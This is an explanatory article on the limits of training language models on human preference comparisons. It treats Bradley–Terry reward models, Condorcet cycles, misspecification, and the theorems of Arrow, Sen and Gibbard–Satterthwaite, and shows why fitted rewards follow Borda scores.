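# Impossibility and Misspecification Theorems for Training AI on Human Preferences

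## How do comparisons become a trained model, and what kinds of limit can be proved?

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a trained language model so that it produces responses people prefer. The data are comparisons in which a person, called a rater, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such choices to build a numerical score for responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Raters disagree with one another, and developers have to resolve those disagreements to produce a single score. Researchers have therefore turned to statistics and to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences are combined into group decisions, for theorems about what such a score can and cannot do.

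### From comparisons to a policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early, detailed account of the procedure, which OpenAI used to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team first trained the model on written demonstrations, then used about 40 contractors as raters. For each of some 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked four to nine responses. The team split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses yielded 36 comparisons. Two raters agreed on a comparison 72.6% of the time.

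The next step is to fit a reward model, a function $r(x,y)$ that gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ one number. Choices are not numbers, so the fit needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

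In words, the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards. A difference of 0 means an even chance, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. Developers choose the reward model that minimises the average log loss over the data, where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected:

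$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The loss on a comparison is close to zero if the reward model gives the chosen response a much higher reward than the rejected one, and large if it gives the chosen response a much lower reward.

The last step changes the language model itself. Theorists treat the model as a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy, the model as it was before this step. Training maximises

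$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$; it is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as they separate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of response it was fitted on, and without a penalty the policy can shrink to a single high-reward answer. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of departure, so a small $\beta$ means strong optimisation.

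This problem has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is a rearrangement. If one substitutes the formula for $\pi^*$ into the objective, the objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. Direct preference optimisation, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model and targets the same optimum by fitting the policy to the comparisons directly.

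### Three groups of raters, and a model that does not fit them

Suppose that 45% of raters rank three responses A≻B≻C, 30% rank them B≻C≻A, and 25% rank them C≻A≻B. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle: 70% prefer A to B (the first and third groups), 75% prefer B to C (the first and second), and 55% prefer C to A (the second and third). Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

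No choice of rewards reproduces these percentages under the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds of A over B are $\ln(70/30) \approx 0.85$ and those of B over C are $\ln(75/25) \approx 1.10$. Reward differences add up, so the model requires log-odds of 1.95 for A over C, or a share of 87.5%, but the actual share is 45%.

This is misspecification, meaning that the data did not arise in the way the fitted model assumes. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the expected log loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over pairs of responses, of the KL divergence between the true choice probability and the fitted one. Each pair is weighted by how often it occurs in the data. If some reward function reproduces the true probabilities on the pairs in the data, the fit converges to those probabilities as the data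 grow. Otherwise it converges to the Bradley–Terry model that is closest by this weighted average, and collecting more of the same data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong probabilities.

Which fit is closest depends on the weights. The table gives the best fit for the three groups under two ways of collecting comparisons, calculated directly from the log loss.

| Comparison | Raters who choose the first | Fit, all pairs equally frequent | Fit, 80% of data on C against A, 10% on each other pair |
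|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 53% | 46% |
| B against C | 75% | 58% | 51% |
| C against A | 55% | 38% | 52% |

When every pair is compared equally often, the rewards rank the responses A, B, C, with A ahead of B by 0.14 and ahead of C by 0.47. Equal frequencies always give the same order as the Borda score, which is a response's average probability of winning its comparisons. If most comparisons are between C and A, the order becomes B, C, A, even though no rater has changed their mind. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that, for small log-odds, the fit is a weighted least-squares projection that discards the cyclic part of the preferences, and that the result depends on which pairs the developers sample as well as on what the raters value.

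*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Its example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college, with a reward model that does not receive users' income. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about a grant for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot provide less of that information, which helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant. In the A/B/C population, the hidden context is the group a rater belongs to. A reward model that received the group as an input could fit all three rankings almost perfectly, whereas a model without it treats the 70% who choose A over B as a noisy reading of one shared opinion. *Social Choice Should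 Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) identifies the same assumption in RLHF, that human choices reflect a single true reward up to noise.

The Bradley–Terry model can still fit the choices of people who disagree. Any split on a single pair corresponds to some reward difference. For a set of pairs, Pukdee and colleagues show that the model fits the choice probabilities if and only if each response $y$ can be given a positive number $h(y)$ such that the odds of choosing $y$ over $y'$ are $h(y)/h(y')$ for every pair. A divided population can meet this condition by chance, in which case the model fits the percentages even though its premise of a shared opinion is false.

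The misfit can also come from the network. The exact formula for $\pi^*$ assumes that the policy can take any distribution over responses, but a policy with limited capacity can express only some reward functions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) therefore qualifies the claim that direct preference optimisation reaches the same optimum.

### Three ways to fail

Some theorems rule out every procedure that meets a list of conditions. They follow the pattern of a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 about rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. As Conitzer and colleagues summarise the conditions, the rule must work for any collection of individual rankings, and its output must be complete and free of cycles. If everyone prefers A to B, so must the group. The group's ranking of A against B may depend only on how individuals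 compare A with B. Arrow proved that with three or more options, only dictatorships meet these conditions, meaning rules under which one fixed person's strict preferences always prevail. A better algorithm cannot get around such a theorem, but people can dispute its conditions. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual response is to weaken the last condition.

Another kind of theorem concerns information. The proof constructs two populations that generate identical data but have different right answers, so no method can be right about both. Suppose the target is average utility and, as before, 55% of raters choose C over A. If each of them gains one unit from getting C and each of the other 45% loses one unit, C is better on average by 0.10. If the 45% each lose two units, A is better by 0.35. The comparisons are the same in both cases. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI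 Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this literature, note that the problem remains when raters choose with Bradley–Terry noise, because the curve $\sigma$ distorts the size of utility differences. Solving it requires a different kind of data. In some of the models they survey, two comparisons from each rater are enough to recover the mix of rater types, but one is not.

Finally, the data may contain the answer, but the training objective may produce a different one. In the A/B/C population, the comparisons show that a majority prefers C to A, but with equal sampling, the log loss produces a reward model that places A above C. The policy step then enlarges the gap. If the reference policy gives each response one third, the formula for $\pi^*$ with $\beta = 1$ yields 40% for A, 35% for B and 25% for C; with $\beta = 0.1$ it yields 79%, 20% and under 1%. The limiting case,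 in which nearly all probability goes to one response despite real support for others, is called preference collapse. Whether this counts as an error depends on the target. The result suits a developer who wanted the highest Borda score, but not one who wanted to respect each majority or keep each response near its share of support. This kind of failure is the easiest to repair in principle, since a different objective on the same comparisons may avoid it.

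### For which populations?

These theorems also differ in how many populations they cover, and informal summaries tend to omit this difference. Many are existence results. For example, Halpern and colleagues report that there exist a set of responses, a numerical description of each response, and a group of raters such that a reward model of a certain restricted form reverses a preference every rater shares. One such case is enough to refute a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often to expect the failure.

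Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022), in *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, studied whether the counterexamples of voting theory survive small random changes to the rankings. In their model, an adversary picks the worst possible set of rankings, then a little random noise perturbs each ranking independently. When one of the voting rules they examined violates Arrow's condition on pairs, or fails to elect an option that beats every other by majority, the failure survives small noise from some starting points, because the counterexamples fill whole regions of the space of populations. Opportunities for small groups to change the outcome by misreporting lie on or near thin boundaries between regions, and with enough voters, noise almost always moves the population away from them. Arrow's theorem itself fails under noise, but for a reason they consider trivial, which comes from how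 Arrow defined a dictator; they leave a slightly strengthened version as an open question. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) had earlier concluded that Condorcet's paradox may be of little practical concern in some natural settings. The cycle in the A/B/C population is not fragile, since it persists as long as fewer than 5% of all raters change their rankings.

Other results are about most populations, so they require a probability distribution over populations. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, estimate by simulation that about 6% of all ways to divide raters among the six rankings of three responses produce a cycle. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives the exact figure, 1/16, for large groups when every division is equally likely. Liu and colleagues also prove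 that with three or more raters, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the responses approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This holds if each rater draws a ranking at random, either uniformly or with popularity weights that stay within fixed bounds.

How far this result applies to real raters depends on how their rankings are distributed. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) calls the uniform assumption highly unrealistic and cites a summary of 37 empirical studies, from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that Condorcet's paradox is probably not widespread. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) points out that under some other distributions, an option that beats all others is certain to exist. The two bodies of work do not directly contradict each other. Liu and colleagues note that the older probability calculations were mostly about elections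 with few candidates, while a language model can produce a great many responses to one prompt. A cycle among minor options can also coexist with a clear overall winner. The probability approaching one applies to randomly drawn rankings and is not a measured frequency.

Results that hold for every population need no such distribution. Liu and colleagues also prove that, when no pair is tied, a reward function that agrees with every majority exists if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. The majorities in the A/B/C population form a cycle, so no reward function of any form agrees with all three. Arrow's theorem implies that every rule other than a dictatorship breaks one of the conditions on some population or pair of populations, but not that every rule fails on every population. For example, if all raters hold the same ranking, a simple majority count returns that ranking.

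## Do the classical voting theorems rule out a fair single reward model?

A reward model gives every response a number, so it also ranks the responses. Raters' own rankings often conflict, and fitting a reward model combines them into one ranking, which is the kind of procedure Arrow's theorem is about. Arrow's theorem and a related theorem by the economist Amartya Sen do not imply that RLHF cannot align a model with everyone, although *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) argues that they do. Of the five conditions in Arrow's theorem, standard RLHF violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, and whether that is unfair depends on how much that condition matters.

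### Arrow's theorem

Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, his article of 1950, asked whether any procedure could pass from individual rankings to a group ranking while meeting "certain natural conditions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in the form that later became standard. They apply to a rule for a fixed, finite set of people and a fixed set of alternatives:

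- *Unrestricted preferences.* The rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings, ties included. Three people and three alternatives already allow 2,197 combinations.
- *Transitive result.* The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Pareto.* If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the result places x above y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* Take two combinations of rankings in which each person compares x with y in the same way. The result must then compare x with y in the same way both times.
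- *No dictator.* There is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.

With more than two alternatives, no rule meets all five conditions. Familiar rules often fail only one. Pairwise majority voting meets four but can produce a cycle, and the Borda count fails only independence.

In the proof, a group is decisive if, for every pair x and y, the result places x above y whenever all the group's members strictly prefer x to y. The group of all people is decisive by the Pareto condition. The proof shows that every decisive group with at least two members contains a smaller decisive group. Since the number of people is finite, repeating this step eventually gives a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator.

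One step of the proof shows that a group that can decide one pair against everyone else can decide every pair. Suppose x comes out above y whenever the members of group G prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. Take any third alternative z and any rankings in which all of G prefer x to z. Now move y so that members of G place it between x and z, and everyone else places it above both. Then x comes out above y by assumption, y comes out above z by Pareto, and x comes out above z by transitivity. Moving y didn't change how anyone compares x with z, so by independence x was also above z in the original rankings. Similar moves cover every other pair, so G is decisive.

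The proof then uses a Condorcet cycle to shrink the decisive group. In the A/B/C population, 45% of raters rank A≻B≻C, 30% rank B≻C≻A and 25% rank C≻A≻B. If the 45% and the 25% together form a decisive group, A must rank above B, because they all prefer A to B. The next step depends on how A and C are ranked.

If A ranks above C, the 45% have prevailed against everyone else, because both other groups prefer C to A. If it doesn't, C is at least level with A and therefore above B, so the 25% have prevailed against everyone else, because both other groups prefer B to C. By independence, a group that prevails alone on a pair once will prevail whenever everyone else opposes it on that pair, and by the spreading step it is then decisive on all pairs. So either the 45% or the 25% are decisive on their own. Because preferences are unrestricted, we can assign these three rankings however we split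 any decisive group, and repeat the argument until a single person is decisive.

This argument depends heavily on independence, and a small change to the A/B/C population shows how a fitted reward model violates it. Suppose the three groups, in the same order as before, make up 40%, 35% and 25% of raters. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the rewards follow the Borda scores, which are 0.55 for B, 0.525 for A and 0.425 for C. Then suppose a quarter of the first group, 10% of all raters, switch from A≻B≻C to A≻C≻B. No one has changed how they rank A against B, and 65% still prefer A. But the scores are now 0.525 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.475 for C, so A has overtaken B.

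### Sen's paradox and the problem of honest reports

Sen's 1970 theorem requires neither independence nor a transitive ranking. It concerns rules that choose one or more acceptable alternatives from the list. Sen required that at least two people each have a private matter on which their own preference is final, so if one of them prefers x to y on such a matter, the rule must not choose y. He also required that the rule never choose y if everyone prefers some available x. No rule can meet both requirements for all possible preferences.

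His example is about a controversial book and two people, Prude and Lewd. In the version in Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation*, Prude most wants nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, then to read it himself, and least wants nobody to read it. Prude gets to decide between reading the book and nobody reading it, and he prefers nobody, which excludes "Prude reads". Lewd gets to decide between reading it and nobody reading it, and he prefers to read it, which excludes "nobody reads". Both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", which excludes "Lewd reads", so no option remains. The conflict arises because both have preferences about what the other person reads, which the textbook calls "nosy" preferences.

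A voting rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a winner they like better by reporting a false ranking. Allan Gibbard, in 1973, and Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved that if a rule picks exactly one winner from people's reported rankings, at least three alternatives can win, and any rankings are possible, then the rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship.

One proof uses Arrow's theorem. Under a strategyproof rule, a change in one person's report can change the winner from x to y only if the old report ranked x above y and the new one ranks y above x. Otherwise, someone whose true preferences matched one of the reports would gain by submitting the other. One can then define a group ranking that places x above y if x wins when everyone moves x and y to the top of their list without changing the order of the two. This ranking meets all of Arrow's conditions except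 non-dictatorship, so it has a dictator, whose favourite always wins under the original rule.

In the 40/35/25 population, lying can help the raters who do it. The 10% who switched to A≻C≻B might have been lying about C. They prefer A to B, and by falsely choosing C over B they give A the highest reward. They need some coordination, because the lie works only if more than 5% but fewer than 20% of all raters tell it. If the whole first group tells it, the top response is C, which they like least. In the 45/30/25 population, no group can get a top response it prefers by lying. The theorem guarantees only that such opportunities exist for some combinations of rankings.

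How much this matters for RLHF is disputable. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, regard strategyproofness as less pressing than in elections because there are so many possible responses and the output is a scoring function instead of a winner. But false comparisons still change the scores, which the policy step turns into response probabilities. A better reason not to worry is that a single rater among many has little influence and presumably little to gain. Small groups can change the outcome mainly when the top scores are close, as they are in the example. This fits the finding of Flanigan and colleagues that random noise usually removes such opportunities in large electorates. An organised campaign by a sizeable share of raters could still change the outcome. Dai and Fleisig suggest that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases may be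 more common problems than deliberate strategy.

### Mishra's argument

Mishra treats RLHF as a vote in which each rater has a consistent ranking of outputs and the developer applies some rule to the rankings. He infers from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can train AI systems while respecting democratic norms. But Arrow proved that no rule meets all five of his conditions, which is a different claim. Whether a unique rule exists depends on which conditions one accepts instead. If one drops independence and adds nothing, many rules remain. Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, replaced independence with a weaker condition, added several mild ones, and proved that exactly one rule satisfies the new list.

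Mishra is right that reasonable voting rules can choose different winners. In his example, 45% of raters rank three outputs 2, 3, 1, 30% rank them 1, 2, 3, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. If only first choices count, output 2 wins with 45%. An instant runoff eliminates output 3, whose supporters prefer output 1 to output 2, so output 1 wins with 55%. (The paper assigns these two winners to the wrong rules, and under pairwise majority voting the three outputs form a cycle.) Conitzer and colleagues give a case with 23 voters in which the Borda count, an instant runoff and a third well-known method each choose a different winner. These examples support Mishra's recommendation that developers publish the rule they use to combine raters' judgments, but not the claim that alignment is impossible.

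Mishra relies on Sen for that claim. Mishra's example has three statements about a political party: it is fascist (1), it is not fascist (2), or its agenda is complicated and fits neither category (3). Rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2, and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that liberal values require ranking 3 above 1 and, because B prefers it, 2 above 3, and that the result conflicts with the Pareto condition. It does not, because the Pareto condition only requires ranking 3 above 1, the one preference the raters share, and the order 2≻3≻1 meets all of these requirements.

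To reproduce Sen's cycle, B would have to rank the statements 1, 2, 3. Both raters would then prefer 1 to 2, and the requirements would place 3 above 1, 1 above 2 and 2 above 3. But that ranking would mean B most wants the model to call the party fascist, whereas Mishra describes B as feeling strongly that it is not.

Even with a valid example, Sen's theorem would not fully fit RLHF. Sen protects choices between options that differ only in something private to one person, such as the colour of their own walls. What a shared chatbot tells everyone about a political party isn't private to any rater. If a model gives different users different answers, each user's answers become more private, and the developer no longer needs one collective choice. But personalisation doesn't remove the paradox if users also care about what other users see. Such preferences are common and often reasonable. One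 example in the Stanford chapter is not wanting others to see instructions for building bombs.

Someone therefore has to decide which preferences about other people count. Arrow called this a value judgment in 1950. He wrote that, formally, a landowner's dislike of factory smoke on his grounds is no different from his distaste for the religion of people on another continent.

Mishra also concludes that any system built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. But Sen's theorem shows only that some combinations of preferences create a conflict. If all users want the same thing, no conflict arises.

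### Ways out and their prices

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle all possible preferences. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black described a restriction on preferences that prevents cycles in majority voting. Suppose raters disagree only about how long an answer should be. Each has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it departs from that length in either direction. If the number of raters is odd, majority preferences then form a ranking, with the median rater's favourite first. Choosing that favourite is also strategyproof.

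The restriction has to hold for the raters, though. It fails in the A/B/C population, because whichever response is in the middle of the line, some group ranks it last. Real responses differ in length, tone, accuracy and political slant at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to Black's pattern, so raters who talk before they judge might produce fewer cycles. A developer can also narrow the range of preferences by choosing raters. According to Mishra, OpenAI selected raters for GPT-4 who agreed with its researchers' preferences. This makes the data more consistent by excluding people who disagree.

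Arrow also assumed that people report only rankings, because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's utility to another's. If raters instead grade each response on a common scale, a developer can order responses by their median grade. For example, if three raters give response A grades of 5, 4 and 1 and all give response B a 3, A ranks first because its median is 4 and B's is 3. With an odd number of raters, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that grading opens possibilities his theorem does not cover.

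Grading requires raters to mean the same thing by the same grade. If their standards can differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. If raters grade a response relative to the others on the screen, the result again depends on the other alternatives, a dependence that grading is supposed to avoid.

A more ambitious option is to measure how strongly people feel. Sen showed that this isn't enough unless one can also compare those strengths between people. Given such comparisons, a developer could maximise average utility. Maskin objects that nobody knows how to verify reported strengths, and that people have a reason to exaggerate them even with only two alternatives. As the earlier utility example showed, raters' choices between responses don't reveal these strengths, so a reward model fitted to those choices doesn't contain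 them.

Randomisation also avoids Arrow's theorem, which is about rules that produce a ranking. Conitzer and colleagues observe that language models already randomise their answers, and that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair. The simplest method is to draw a rater at random and give that rater's favourite response. In the A/B/C population, this yields A 45% of the time, B 30% and C 25%. All raters have equal influence, and none can gain by lying about their preferences.

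But the method uses only first choices, so a response that everyone ranks second never appears, while a dangerous response that a small group ranks first appears in proportion to the group's size. Maximal lotteries, which set probabilities using pairwise majorities, avoid some of these problems. Standard RLHF also has a random policy, but its probabilities come from a single reward ranking, to which Arrow's theorem still applies.

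### Is independence worth keeping?

Most of the literature gives up independence, and Maskin offers the most developed argument for doing so. He first explains why independence is appealing, with an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump > Kasich > Rubio, 35% rank Kasich > Trump > Rubio, and 25% rank Rubio > Kasich > Trump. Trump wins on first choices, although 60% prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes votes that would otherwise go to Kasich. Independence rules out voting rules that allow this kind of vote splitting.

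Independence also excludes useful information. Suppose 45% of people rank x above y and 55% rank y above x. If the 45% place a third alternative z between x and y, they probably see a larger gap between the two than if they place z below both. Maskin proves this for an observer with no prior information that distinguishes the alternatives. Take any three utility levels, such as 10, 6 and 1, with x highest. The gap between x and y is 9 if z is in the middle and 4 if y is in the middle. The two arrangements are equally likely for this observer, so the gap is larger on average when z is in the middle. If the 55% rank z last, the Borda count puts x first when the 45% rank z in the middle, but y first when they also rank z last. Independence forbids this change because everyone ranks x and y in the same order in both cases.

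Maskin's weaker condition requires the same result for x and y only if each person also ranks the same number of alternatives between them in both cases. The condition still rules out vote splitting in the primary example, because no voter who changes position ever ranks Rubio between Trump and Kasich.

Dictatorships also meet the weaker condition, so Maskin adds more conditions. The rule must work for all preferences, and it must treat all people equally and all alternatives equally. If an alternative rises in someone's ranking, it must not fall in the result, and any tie it was in must break in its favour. If several separate populations produce the same strict ranking, the top alternative in that ranking must also come first in the combined population. Small changes in the population must not cause abrupt reversals. The Borda count is the only rule that meets all these conditions.

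Maskin's proof relies on a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finitely many voters by adding a condition that limits the effect of small changes in preferences. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) studies rules other than Borda under Maskin's weaker condition.

Maskin's theorem partly supports standard reward modelling, because a flexible reward model also ranks responses by Borda score when every pair is compared equally often. This support is weaker for real training data. Unequal sampling changes the order, as it did in the A/B/C population. The inference about strength of preference also assumes a fixed list of alternatives, but developers generate the responses, and adding near-copies of one response can change how the others rank. Raters can also exploit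 the Borda count by giving false comparisons, as the earlier example showed.

### Elections and reward models

Conitzer and colleagues treat social choice mainly as a source of tools. They see the practical work as comparing the methods that become available once we give up independence. Social choice also has methods for choosing a representative panel of raters, and for selecting a small set of answers that together reflect a divided population. A model could list these answers in one response. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest letting raters choose the form of their feedback, from comparisons to free text.

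Dai and Fleisig are more cautious about applying results from voting to RLHF. The table shows the differences they list between the two and what each implies for Arrow's theorem.

| | Elections | RLHF | Implication for Arrow's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | A fixed, finite list | Samples from an endless space of prompts and responses | None, since three alternatives are enough |
| Input | Voters often rank all candidates | Each rater compares a few pairs, and few raters see any one response | The problem gets harder, since the theorem holds even with full rankings |
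| Output | One winner or a few | A score for any response, including new ones | Scores imply a ranking, so the theorem still applies, and errors on new responses come on top |
| Evaluation | Conditions on the rule, or loss of utility | Accuracy on new comparisons, or quality of the policy | A reward model can do well on accuracy and still break a condition |

These differences don't remove the impossibility, but they change which conditions are worth asking for. Dai and Fleisig warn against naively reading Arrow's theorem as proof that direct public input is unworkable. They propose versions of the voting conditions that apply to scores on unseen responses. These versions need care, because the counterpart to respecting the majority requires a higher score for the response with the higher average utility, which may be the one that most raters like less.

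Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, uses Arrow's theorem only as motivation. She notes that its formal conditions do not transfer directly, because Arrow dealt with rankings of discrete alternatives while RLHF fits continuous rewards to probabilistic choices. She takes from the theorem that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral. This reading is fair, but perhaps more modest than it needs to be. When each rater has a consistent ranking, the fitted rewards are a function of those rankings and produce a ranking themselves, so the theorem does apply.

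In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) cite Arrow, Sen and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but their central claim doesn't depend on any voting theorem. In their model, each group accepts some responses and rejects others, and a universally aligned policy may give only responses that every group accepts. They argue that disagreement makes such a policy impossible. However, they define disagreement as one group accepting a response that another rejects, and both groups could still accept a different response. Their conclusion requires that no response is acceptable to all groups, and it follows immediately from that assumption. They also credit Gibbard and Satterthwaite with the result that a welfare-maximising policy spreads its probability evenly over the groups' favourite responses. The theorem is about rules that choose a single winner and who can gain by misreporting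 their preferences, and it does not include this result.

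## What does a reward model learn from raters who disagree?

When raters disagree, a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by Borda score, provided the data and the model meet some idealised conditions. A response's Borda score reflects how often raters prefer it to other responses, not how much they gain from it. The reward model can therefore rank one response first even though another would leave people better off on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the Borda result to RLHF in 2023, but its core dates from a 1928 paper on chess tournaments.

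### Hidden context as a variable

Fix a prompt, and let $a$ and $b$ be two responses to it. Siththaranjan and colleagues write the utility of $a$ as $u(a,z)$. The reward model receives $a$ as input but never receives $z$, which stands for everything else that affects the choice. For any given $z$, the rater picks the response with the higher utility, or picks at random if the two are equal. The comparisons come from many values of $z$, so with enough of them a developer can estimate

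$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big] + \tfrac12 \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) = u(b,z)\big].$$

Four kinds of hidden context fit this description. If raters have different values, $z$ is the identity of the rater. If a developer merges data that raters produced under different instructions, $z$ is the objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. $z$ can also be a fact that the rater knew but the model did not receive, such as the date of the comparison. It can also represent human error, such as when a rater misjudges the utility of each response by a random amount.

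The definition treats considered values and mistakes alike, and $p(a,b)$ doesn't show which of them caused the disagreement. If 30% of choices go against the majority, 30% of raters may hold a different view, or all raters may share one view and choose against it by mistake 30% of the time.

### Why the fit follows Borda scores

Suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from a fixed distribution $q$ over a finite list. The expected log loss is then

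$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{a,b} q(a)\,q(b)\,p(a,b)\,\log \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big).$$

At the minimum, a small change in any one reward makes no difference to the loss, so the derivative with respect to $r(a)$ is zero. Working out this derivative and dividing by $q(a)$ gives, for every response $a$,

$$\sum_b q(b)\,p(a,b) \;=\; \sum_b q(b)\,\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big).$$

The left side is the Borda score of $a$, its average probability of winning against an opponent drawn from $q$. The right side is the average win probability that the fitted model predicts for $a$. (Both sums include $a$ against itself, which counts as one half.) So the fitted model matches every response's average win probability, even when its predictions for individual pairs are wrong.

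To finish the proof, define $f(t) = \sum_b q(b)\,\sigma(t-r(b))$, which is the same function for every response. By the equation above, the Borda score of $a$ equals $f(r(a))$. Since $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, so is $f$. A response therefore has a higher reward than another if and only if it has a higher Borda score.

In the A/B/C population with all pairs equally frequent, A wins 70% of its comparisons with B and 45% of those with C, so its Borda score, the average of the two, is 0.575. B scores 0.525 and C scores 0.40. The fitted rewards, scaled to sum to zero, are about 0.20 for A, 0.07 for B and −0.27 for C. The model therefore predicts that A beats B 53.4% of the time and C 61.6%. Both predictions are far from the true rates, but their average is 57.5%, exactly A's true average.

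In elections, the Borda count usually awards points by position. With three candidates, first place gets two points, second gets one and last gets none. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* explains that this produces the same order as the pairwise definition. A averages 1.15 points per rater, B averages 1.05 and C averages 0.80, each twice its pairwise score.

### What the proof needs

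The argument assumes that the developer has unlimited data, so that observed win rates equal the true ones, and that the reward model can give each response any score, independently of the others. A real network scores all responses with the same parameters, so it can't always adjust one reward while holding the rest fixed. The equation may therefore fail for individual responses.

The distribution $q$ matters because a response's Borda score depends on which opponents it faces. In the earlier example, 80% of comparisons were between C and A, and the fitted order was B, C, A. Those frequencies correspond to drawing A and C eight times as often as B. Against opponents drawn this way, the Borda scores are 0.524 for B, 0.509 for C and 0.488 for A, which gives the fitted order, as the theorem implies. With more than three responses, some sampling schemes don't correspond to any single $q$. Each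 response then faces its own mix of opponents, and a response may have a high win rate only because its opponents were weak.

In RLHF, each response is usually compared with others generated by a language model. If that model is the reference policy, a response's Borda score is its chance of being preferred to a random response from that policy.

The loss must also have a minimum. If raters always prefer A to everything else, the loss keeps falling as A's reward grows, so no finite value is best. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives the condition that rules this out: however the items are split into two groups, some item in the second must have beaten some item in the first. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead add a small penalty on large rewards. The proof still holds with this penalty when all pairs are equally frequent, because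 the penalty only adds another term that increases with $r(a)$.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the data include the minority's votes. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. The fitted rewards then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the A/B/C population, each response wins one contest and loses one, so all three get the same reward.

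### From chess to chatbots

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed what we now call the Bradley–Terry model in 1928, to measure the strength of chess players in tournaments where some pairs play more games than others. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* explains that Zermelo also proved that in balanced tournaments, where every pair plays equally often, the fitted strengths rank the players in the same order as their total scores. This holds for any finite set of results in which the fitted strengths are finite. Unlimited data are needed only for conclusions about the whole population of raters.

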